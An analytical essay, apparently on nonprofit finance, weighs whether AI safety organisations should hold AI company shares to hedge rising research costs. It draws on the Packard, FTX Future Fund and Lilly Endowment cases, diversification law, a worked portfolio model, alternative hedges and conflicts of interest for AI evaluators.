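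Other foundations lost money too, but less. The Ford Foundation's assets fell 38% between 2000 and late 2002, from $14.5 billion to $9 billion, according to Education Week's *A Downturn in Grants* (2002). The Rockefeller Foundation, which had 34% of its money in bonds and real estate, lost 6.7% in 2001 (The Daily Record, 2003). Packard lost 63% in three years, and the grants it paid in 2001 and 2002 account for only about a tenth of that loss.

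The trustees decided in the summer of 2002, after most of the losses had occurred, to halve their holdings in both companies by the end of 2007. It was hard to know how fast to sell. Education Week (2002) reported that the endowment was worth about $3.7 billion in early November, so it recovered by roughly 30% in the last weeks of the year.

Packard's costs fell little when its Hewlett-Packard shares did, because the cost of running a preschool or a clinic doesn't depend on the share price. The foundation froze its own salaries only for the first half of 2002, and it gave laid-off staff at least three months' pay.

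### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the Future Fund from a fortune held mostly in FTX and related crypto assets. In early 2022, the FTX Future Fund promised in *Announcing the Future Fund* to grant at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion, and it listed safe AI among its main interests. By September 1 it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022).

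FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and the fund's team resigned the same day. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) noted that some university researchers never got money they had counted on, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to.

*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that the fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. Bankman-Fried's donations also included $6.5 million for the Center for AI Safety, and Nover reports in *Hard Numbers* that FTX's new managers later considered trying to recover that money. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, one grantee's account, mentions $5 million for Ought, which builds AI tools for reasoning, and grants to many independent safety researchers. Independent researchers who relied on a single grant had the least protection.

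The Alignment Research Center (ARC) came through FTX's collapse well. It hadn't spent most of the $1.25 million it had received from FTX, so it set the whole amount aside and had returned it, less expenses, by 2024. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) says other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave ARC the same amount in November 2022, according to its listing *Alignment Research Center*, though the listing doesn't describe the grant as a replacement.

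Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley group that runs the online forum LessWrong, was in a much worse position. It had received about $4 million and had spent or committed nearly all of it, partly on renovating a property. It still had to pay those bills, and by early 2023 it had run out of money. In late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank and planned to spend $3 million over the next year, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. (FTX can be only part of the reason for that, two years after the collapse.)

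#### Claims for repayment

American law often lets the managers of a bankrupt company reclaim money it gave away in the two years before it failed, and sometimes earlier. FTX's bankruptcy managers had a list of more than 1,200 donations. They collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing anyone, according to the court examiner, cited in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. Effective Ventures US, the legal home of several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay all $22.5 million it had received in 2022, according to *habryka's quick takes*. BERI, a Berkeley charity that supports existential risk research, also returned everything it had received from FTX.

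The deadline for most new claims was November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. So for two years, a group that still had its grant couldn't be sure it could keep the money.

### Market losses and fraud

Packard's shares lost value, but the foundation still owned them. It could sell some, pay what it had promised, and choose which programs to keep. Its grantees lost future grants but kept the money they already had.

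Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from FTX customers, and a jury convicted him in 2023. Some of the money he gave away may have belonged to those customers, which is why his grantees lost past grants as well as future ones. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. That stake became extremely valuable, but the proceeds went to FTX's creditors, not to the charities Bankman-Fried had supported.

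A nonprofit that buys AI shares with its own cash can lose no more than it paid for them, and it doesn't risk having to return that cash because a donor committed fraud. That risk comes from relying on donations, and owning shares in a wider range of AI companies doesn't reduce it. ARC got through the FTX collapse because it had unspent cash and other donors. Most of today's AI-rich donors own shares in companies with real products and customers, so Packard is probably the closer comparison for them. But falling prices can also expose a fraud, since customers who try to withdraw their money may find it missing. FTX failed after crypto prices had been falling for a year.

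The cost of safety research didn't fall to make up for the lost grants. ARC's advertised salaries, for example, stayed the same. Those costs had no particular connection to crypto, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy.

### Why costs are slow to fall

An employer can raise salaries within weeks to match outside offers, but cutting them is much harder. People resent a pay cut, and those with the best alternatives tend to leave first. Most employers therefore freeze pay and let inflation lower its real value. At 3% inflation, a freeze takes more than three years to reduce real pay by 10%.

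Layoffs save money sooner, but notice and severance reduce the savings at first. If a nonprofit lays off a researcher who costs $300,000 a year, with a month's notice and three months' severance, it saves $200,000 in the first year. It also loses whatever that person knew about unfinished projects.

Leases have the same problem. A nonprofit that has leased chips keeps paying the old rent after market rents fall, so it can't expect cheaper compute to offset a loss on its AI shares.

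Berea College in Kentucky charges no tuition and relied on investments to cover 74% of its costs. The Daily Record reported that its endowment fell 26% in two years, to $647 million. If Berea had kept spending the same share of its endowment, it would have had to cut its budget by about 19%. Its costs had not fallen along with the endowment, so it was considering dropping courses and reducing professors' pay.

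This matters for the size of a hedge. Suppose that when AI shares rise by 40%, the invented nonprofit's $10 million of costs rise by 6%, or $600,000. If costs fell by the same amount whenever the shares fell by 40%, holding $1.5 million of AI equity would offset both changes exactly. But suppose that costs stay flat in a slump:

| AI equity held | Shortfall if shares rise 40% | Shortfall if shares fall 40% |
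|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | None |
| $750,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $1.5 million | None | $600,000 |

With $1.5 million in shares, the nonprofit has the same shortfall as it would with none, but in a slump instead of a boom. With $750,000, it is $300,000 short in either case, which makes its budget predictable. In general, if large gains and large losses on the shares are equally likely, and costs rise with the shares but never fall with them, the holding that minimizes risk is half what it would be if costs also fell.

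### A foundation that gained

The Lilly family created Lilly Endowment, an Indianapolis foundation, in 1937 with shares in their drug company, Eli Lilly, and it has held most of its money in the company ever since. Its assets grew from $79.9 billion at the end of 2024 to $105.9 billion a year later, according to Lilly Endowment's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and about 97% of its investments were in shares, mainly Eli Lilly's. Its approved grants rose by half, from $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion. Bloomberg's *Lilly Endowment Hits $80 Billion, Topping Gates as Largest in US* (2025) reported that sales of the company's weight-loss and diabetes drugs had already made the Endowment the largest private foundation in the United States, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

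Lilly Endowment would almost certainly have much less to give away today if it had diversified decades ago. But Packard's trustees could have said something similar in 1999, and neither foundation could have known which company would do better. The value of Lilly's holding still swings widely. HoldingsIntel lists it at $99.1 billion at the end of 2025, $84.5 billion three months later and $108.4 billion three months after that. The first change was a loss of $14.6 billion, more than Packard's whole endowment at its peak.

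Lilly is also well placed to survive a crash. At the end of 2025 it owed only about $138 million in grants for later years, less than 4% of what it had approved that year, and its operating costs were about $26 million. If its shares halved in value, it could approve fewer grants the next year and still keep most of its existing grant commitments. The charities that depend on it would bear most of the loss. A research nonprofit would find it much harder to cut spending because its money goes to staff and leases.

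Lilly's gain didn't come from hedging either. Its grants support religion, education and community development, which don't become much more expensive when a drug company prospers.

### Volatility drag

A volatile investment can grow more slowly than a steadier one with the same average yearly return, an effect investors call volatility drag. An investment that gains 30% one year and loses 30% the next turns $100 into $130 and then $91. With swings of 15%, $100 becomes $115 and then $97.75. The average yearly return is zero in both cases, but the bigger swings lose more money.

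For an investment with an average yearly return of m and a volatility of σ, the compound growth rate is roughly

m − σ²/2

Michael Dickens used this formula to compare AI shares with the whole stock market. He assumed that the market has a volatility of 15% and compounds at 5% a year, which means its average return is about 6.1%. AI shares with the same average return but a volatility of 30% would compound at about 1.6% a year (6.1% − 4.5%). At those rates, $10 million would grow in 20 years to about $26.5 million in the market and about $13.8 million in AI shares.

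These are typical outcomes. The average across all outcomes is the same for both investments, because a few enormous gains pull up the average for AI shares. A charity that cares only about its average output (a γ of zero) could ignore the drag, but a charity that needs to keep its team together shouldn't.

AI shares would need an average return of about 9.5% to compound at 5%. They might earn some of that extra return, because they tend to fall with other shares in recessions, and investors usually want a higher return for risk they can't diversify away. But *Evolution, Not Revolution* (2014), a law review article on charitable investment, explains that investors generally don't earn extra return for a risk they could have avoided by owning more kinds of shares.

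The drag depends on the volatility of the whole portfolio, so a small hedge causes little of it. If the hypothetical nonprofit keeps 15% of its reserve in AI shares and the rest in cash, the reserve's volatility is about 4.5% and the drag is 0.1 percentage points a year. To stay at 15%, the nonprofit has to sell some shares after gains and buy more after losses.

### The legal duty to diversify

Most American states regulate how charities invest through their own versions of the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (UPMIFA, 2006). It was written by NCCUSL, a national body of lawyers that drafts model laws for states to adopt. The act covers almost all the money a charity invests, including ordinary reserves. Justia's *2012 California Codes* (2012) shows that California, where METR and the Center for AI Safety are based, has adopted the act's duty to diversify.

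UPMIFA requires a charity to diversify unless it reasonably decides that "because of special circumstances, the purposes of the fund are better served without diversification." According to the official comments, that decision must rest on the charity's needs and not solely on a donor's benefit. Keeping a donor's shares in the hope of further gifts may be appropriate, depending on the circumstances. A donor can set different rules in the written terms of a gift, although legal scholars disagree about whether courts would enforce an order not to diversify.

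The act also lists eight factors that a charity must consider when relevant, including an asset's "special relationship or special value, if any," to the charity's purposes. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charities* suggests that this factor and the exception for special circumstances could together support a portfolio made up entirely of investments related to the charity's mission.

The special-relationship clause fits a cost hedge poorly, though. According to the comments, the clause matters more the more a charity uses the asset to do its work. A safety nonprofit uses Nvidia shares only to make money. If it bought Nvidia chips mainly for its own experiments, they wouldn't be subject to the act's investment rules, which exclude assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its work.

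The list also requires a charity to consider inflation, its need to pay out money and its other resources. Inflation gives better support for a cost hedge, because a board could reasonably argue that rising research costs are a form of inflation that ordinary bonds don't cover. But the factor on other resources is close to Merton's rule about outside income, and a board whose donors already hold much of their wealth in AI stock would have trouble explaining why the charity needed more.

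A small hedge probably doesn't need the exception. Under the act, charities must judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, and a reserve with 10% in a fund of AI companies and the rest in bonds and other shares is still diversified. A nonprofit that put most of its reserve into AI shares would need the exception, and the cost argument couldn't establish the special circumstances it requires, because a holding far above the 2h* limit makes the budget less predictable. Holding shares in twenty AI companies wouldn't solve this. The comments to an earlier model law for trusts, which *Evolution, Not Revolution* quotes, give the example of an investor in 1973 who owned only international oil companies and so took a risk that offered no extra expected return.

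Private foundations, which include many of the field's funders, face a separate federal tax on investments that jeopardize their charitable purposes. The IRS's *Investments Made for Charitable Purposes* (2015) says that foundation managers don't have to choose the highest return or the lowest risk if they use ordinary care and prudence. Adler & Colvin's *IRS Clarifies Position on Private Foundation Mission-Related Investments Under Section 4944* (2015) explains that the IRS wanted this guidance to be consistent with UPMIFA. The guidance helps a foundation that invests to further its mission, but it doesn't show that a hedge against rising costs counts as such an investment.

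Courts judge how carefully the board made the decision, not how the investment turned out. A board that buys AI shares should therefore record which costs it wants to protect, how it estimated the correlation and what its donors already own. New York requires charities to review at least once a year any decision not to diversify. Lawmakers added this rule after Bernard Madoff's fraud wiped out several charities. Under UPMIFA, a nonprofit that receives Anthropic shares as a gift must decide within a reasonable time whether to keep them.

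## A worked example of a safety nonprofit's portfolio

A board considering AI stock needs to know how much to buy and how much it would help. The hypothetical safety nonprofit in this example is five times the size of the one in earlier sections, and it also depends on gifts. Its planned work would cost $50 million at today's prices. It expects to pay for this with a $30 million endowment, held in cash and short-term bonds, and $20 million in gifts. It has no surplus, so any unexpected cost would leave it short.

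The model covers one year. By the end of the year, the cost of the plan and the price of AI shares have both changed. The shortfall is the extra money the group would then need to finish everything it planned.

### The assumptions

Every figure here is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planned work | $50 million | Invented |
| Endowment | $30 million | Invented |
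| Expected gifts | $20 million | Invented |
| Volatility of costs | 10% | A guess, lower than the earlier 15% because researchers' pay has not moved enough to support that |
| Volatility of AI equity | 35% | Close to the record of a large chip fund |
| Correlation between costs and AI equity | 0.3, then 0.7 | The evidence so far makes 0.3 optimistic and 0.7 very unlikely |
| Return on AI equity beyond what cash pays | None | Leaves only the hedging effect |
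| Change in gifts when AI equity gains 1% | None, then 0.4% | A guess |

More data is available on the volatility of AI stock than on the example's other inputs. In its mid-2026 fact sheet, iShares listed the three-year volatility of its large fund of chip-company shares as 35.47%. By the end of October the figure was 39.31%. ETF Central puts the fund's one-year volatility at about 47%.

There is less evidence for the assumption that costs rise when AI companies do well. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree, especially given the "skyrocketing comp" at AI companies. This supports a positive correlation but doesn't show how large it is.

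### If gifts are certain

With no AI shares, the standard deviation of the shortfall is 10% of $50 million, or $5.0 million. At a correlation of 0.3, the holding of AI shares that minimizes it is $50 million × 0.3 × 0.10/0.35, or $4.3 million, which lowers the standard deviation to $4.8 million. Putting half the endowment into AI shares raises it to $6.1 million.

At a correlation of 0.7, the best holding is $10 million and the typical surprise falls to $3.6 million. That would be a useful hedge, but the group would have to be right about the correlation:

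| True correlation | Best holding | Typical surprise with no shares | With $4.3 million | With $10 million | With $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.4 million | $5.0 million | $5.1 million | $5.8 million | $6.9 million |
| 0.3 | $4.3 million | $5.0 million | $4.8 million | $5.2 million | $6.1 million |
| 0.5 | $7.1 million | $5.0 million | $4.4 million | $4.4 million | $5.1 million |
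| 0.7 | $10.0 million | $5.0 million | $4.1 million | $3.6 million | $4.0 million |

If the group expects a correlation of 0.7 and buys $10 million of AI stock, but the true correlation is 0.3, it ends up slightly worse off than if it had bought none. If the correlation is 0.1, even $4.3 million is too much.

A mistake about the volatility of AI equity matters less. If the volatility is 47% instead of 35%, the best holding at a correlation of 0.3 falls to $3.2 million, because each dollar of shares moves more, but that holding still removes 9% of the variance.

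#### Risk aversion and expected returns

With a risk aversion (γ) of 2, Merton's rule halves the hedge, to $2.1 million at a correlation of 0.3 and $5 million at 0.7. The smaller holding still achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction in variance, because each additional dollar of hedge reduces variance by less than the one before.

If the group also expects AI equity to earn 5 percentage points a year more than cash, the same rule with a γ of 2 gives a further holding of about $10.2 million. Only the original $2.1 million would be a hedge against its costs, and it would hold the rest for the expected return.

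### If gifts follow AI shares

Suppose that gifts rise by 0.4% whenever AI equity gains 1%. The group's $20 million of expected gifts then gives it a shadow investment of $8 million in AI equity. At a correlation of 0.3, it wants only $4.3 million in total, so it should buy none. At 0.7, it wants $10 million and should buy $2 million.

Buying the $2 million of shares would barely reduce the typical surprise. At a correlation of 0.7, the gifts alone reduce it from $5.0 million to $3.64 million, and the purchase lowers it further to $3.57 million. At a correlation of 0.3, buying $4.3 million of shares on top of the gifts would raise the typical surprise from $4.9 million to $5.5 million.

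At a correlation of 0.3, a response of just over 0.2% is already enough to remove the reason to buy.

METR might have a lower figure than most because it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and employees of the trading firm Jane Street. But it also gets money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its income isn't wholly separate from AI wealth.

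Gifts can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a donor losing interest. Suppose this alone makes gifts vary by 20%, or $4 million. If the group holds no shares and its gifts have no link to AI, the typical surprise is then $6.4 million. The $4.3 million hedge lowers it to $6.2 million. Such a group would gain more from a firm commitment by its largest donor than from any holding of AI shares.

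### Three scenarios

The typical surprise is a poor guide to extreme years, which could force a nonprofit to lay off staff. Consider three of them:

- a boom, in which AI shares double and costs rise by 30%
- a crash while AI advances, in which the shares lose 60% and costs still rise by 10%
- a slump, in which the shares lose 60% and costs fall by 5%

The table gives the shortfall in millions of dollars:

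| AI equity held | Gifts | Boom | Crash while AI advances | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Certain | 15.0 | 5.0 | Surplus of 2.5 |
| $4.3 million | Certain | 10.7 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| $15 million | Certain | None | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| None | Follow AI shares | 7.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| $4.3 million | Follow AI shares | 2.7 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| $15 million | Follow AI shares | Surplus of 8.0 | 18.8 | 11.3 |

If the group's gifts are guaranteed, its largest shortfall comes in the boom unless it holds a lot of AI stock. Holding $15 million would eliminate the boom shortfall but leave the group $14 million short in the crash, nearly as large a gap as it would face in the boom with no AI stock. If the group wanted only to minimize its largest shortfall across the three outcomes, it would hold $6.25 million and be $8.75 million short in both the boom and the crash.

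If gifts rise and fall with AI share prices, the worst outcome is a crash in AI shares while AI advances, however much stock the group holds. Each extra dollar of shares adds 60 cents to the group's losses in that case. With $15 million in shares, the group loses $9 million on them, receives $4.8 million less in gifts and needs $5 million more for its costs.

#### How realistic the scenarios are

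The hedge looks better in the boom than in the model, where a correlation of 0.3 means that costs would typically rise by only about 9% when AI shares doubled.

The first half of 2026 falls somewhere between the two. According to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), the main index of American chip shares rose from 7,083 at the end of 2025 to a record 14,635 on June 22. Over roughly the same months, METR raised its advertised pay by about 13%, and the one-year rent of an H100 chip rose by about a third. If a fifth of the group's budget went to compute and its other costs rose as fast as METR's pay, its total costs would have risen by about 17%, and it would have needed to hedge only the part of that increase it hadn't expected.

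The second half of the year has looked like a milder version of the crash. The chip index fell more than 10% on each of two days in November, and by December 4 it was about 36% below its June record, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026). AI kept improving during those months. The December 4 fall followed a report that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was almost 20% below its target. Disappointing sales can lower AI share prices without lowering the cost of hiring researchers.

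If the group had put $4.3 million into the chip index at the start of the year, it would have had $8.9 million on June 22 but only $5.7 million on December 4. A pay rise granted in June is still in the budget in December, so to pay for it with the gain on its shares, the group would have needed to sell some of them when it raised salaries.

The assumed 60% fall is larger than the chip fund's largest fall in the past five years, which ETF Central lists as about 46%. Single companies' shares can fall further, as Nvidia's did in 2022, and can also move very differently from one another. In November, Nvidia's shares lost 25% and Broadcom's less than 1%, so $4.3 million of Nvidia would have lost about $1.1 million and the same amount of Broadcom about $24,000. That month David Kelly, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, urged investors to diversify their AI holdings, according to Xinhua's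 *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026).

Owning a range of AI stocks wouldn't protect the group from losing gifts and savings together. During a sell-off on November 25, Nvidia fell 7% and the chip-rental firm CoreWeave 10%, while Anthropic's shares dropped to about $79, below their $83 offering price (ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%*, 2026). If a nonprofit had owned Nvidia and CoreWeave and expected gifts of Anthropic stock, its savings and its expected gifts would both have lost value that morning.

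### Other uses of the same money

The group could protect its plan in other ways that take a similar amount of money or less. The next table assumes that gifts follow AI shares unless a grant agreement prevents it, and that $10 million of the plan is compute whose price rises and falls with the group's other costs. Shortfalls are again in millions of dollars:

| What the group does | Boom | Crash while AI advances | Slump |
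|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Moves $4.3 million into AI equity | 2.7 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| Raises an extra $4.3 million and keeps it in cash | 2.7 | 5.5 | Surplus of 2.0 |
| Fixes the price of $10 million of compute | 4.0 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Gets its $20 million in grants indexed to its costs | 9.0 | 3.0 | Surplus of 1.5 |
| Plans $4.3 million less work | 1.4 | 5.1 | Surplus of 1.8 |

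#### A larger cash reserve

An extra $4.3 million in cash helps the group as much in the boom as moving $4.3 million of its endowment into AI shares that then double, and the group would still have the cash in a crash. The extra cash is also much better at preventing large shortfalls in ordinary years. If gifts are certain and surprises follow a bell curve, the group has a 16% chance of ending up more than $5 million short. The extra cash cuts that chance to 3%, while the shares cut it only to 15%.

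This comparison favors cash because the cash is new money, whereas the group can buy shares with money it already has. A group that can't raise a reserve from donors has to build one by doing less work.

#### A smaller program

Cutting $4.3 million of planned work protects the group slightly better than the extra cash in both the boom and the crash, because the work it cuts would also have become more expensive. The cut also requires no new donor. But at $300,000 a year per researcher, the group loses about 14 researcher-years of work, even if nothing goes wrong.

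The group can reduce this loss by postponing the $4.3 million of work instead of canceling it. If costs and gifts are still on plan halfway through the year, it can start the work then. The group can delay a new project this way, but it can't delay paying its current staff.

#### Fixed-price compute

Leasing $10 million of compute at a fixed price might take a deposit of about $2.5 million, since leases usually require a quarter in advance. Suppose chip rents typically differ from expectations by 25%, and salaries and other costs vary independently of them. If gifts are certain, the lease reduces the typical surprise in the group's budget from $5.0 million to $4.3 million. AI equity could reduce it by as much only if its correlation with the group's costs were about 0.5.

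The lease saves the group $3 million in the boom and costs it an extra $500,000 in the slump. It doesn't cover salaries, so it can't replace a reserve.

#### Grants indexed to costs

A funder could promise to raise its grants whenever the cost of research rises. If the whole $20 million followed the group's costs exactly, the typical surprise would fall to $3.0 million, lower than AI equity can achieve even at a correlation of 0.7. The indexed grants help most in the crash, where they turn a $4.8 million loss of gifts into a $2 million gain. In the boom, the group does slightly worse than it would with gifts that followed AI shares.

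A funder may not want to cover whatever the group spends, because the group would then have less reason to economize. The funder could instead tie the grant to an index of advertised salaries at AI companies, which the group can't control. If the index were as volatile as the group's costs and had a correlation of 0.8 with them, the typical surprise would be $3.6 million, still about as good as holding AI equity with a correlation of 0.7.

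The difficulty is finding a funder who will agree. A funder with large holdings of AI shares could easily afford the increases in a boom, but if the shares crashed while AI kept advancing, it would owe more just as its wealth fell. It might insist on capping the increases at, say, 15% a year. In the boom, that cap would cut the increase from $6 million to $3 million.

The lease is probably the easiest place for this group to start, if it is confident it needs the chips. It could then ask its main funder for an indexed grant and postpone some new projects until the funder answers. None of these steps requires estimating how AI shares move with the group's costs.

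### What variance leaves out

A nonprofit that owns shares in the companies it assesses has a conflict of interest, which a variance calculation doesn't include. A damaging report could reduce the value of its savings, so readers could reasonably doubt a favorable one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, recommends that lead auditors own no direct equity in the company they audit and disclose indirect holdings, such as shares held through a fund. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes any staff member with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. That remedy fails if the nonprofit itself owns the shares, because everyone who works there then has some interest in their price. In American health research, according to RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public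 Health Service-Funded Research*, scientists must disclose personal holdings above $5,000 in a related company, and a health-sector fund may count too. By that standard, an AI evaluator that held a chip fund might still have a conflict, although a broad index fund would give it a much smaller stake. METR was once open to limited donations from employees of AI companies and now refuses them, so it would be odd for it to buy the companies' shares. For a group that evaluates AI companies, a hedge that lowers the typical surprise by about $230,000 isn't worth the doubt it would cast on the group's findings, though a group that does only theoretical research has less to lose.

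### How to put in other figures

A nonprofit can repeat the calculation with a spreadsheet in an afternoon. The figures in parentheses are for the group above after it fixes the price of its compute.

1. Add up the cost of planned work, and subtract anything with a fixed price, such as rent or leased chips ($50 million − $10 million = $40 million).
2. Compare past budgets with what the same work ended up costing, and estimate the typical surprise as a percentage (about 11%). Leave out changes in cost that came from hiring more people or changing the plan.
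3. Choose the shares or fund, and look up its volatility (35%).
4. Choose a correlation between costs and the shares. Without good evidence for more, use 0.3 at most, and try 0.1 as well.
5. Multiply the cost by the correlation and by the volatility of costs, then divide by the volatility of the shares ($40 million × 0.3 × 0.11/0.35 = $3.8 million). For a γ of 2, take half ($1.9 million). If gifts and endowment together differ much from planned costs, apply Merton's hedging share to that total instead.
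6. Ask the main donors what they own and how a fall in AI shares would affect their giving. Multiply expected gifts by the estimated response ($20 million × 0.4 = $8 million), and subtract the result from the answer to step 5. If nothing is left, there is no cost reason to buy (−$6.1 million, so the group should buy nothing).
7. If something is left, work out the shortfall in a boom, a crash while AI advances and a slump. Check that the group could meet its payroll in the worst of them without selling the shares.

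A board that expects a correlation of 0.1 can skip the calculation, because even the best holding would reduce the typical surprise by only 0.5%.
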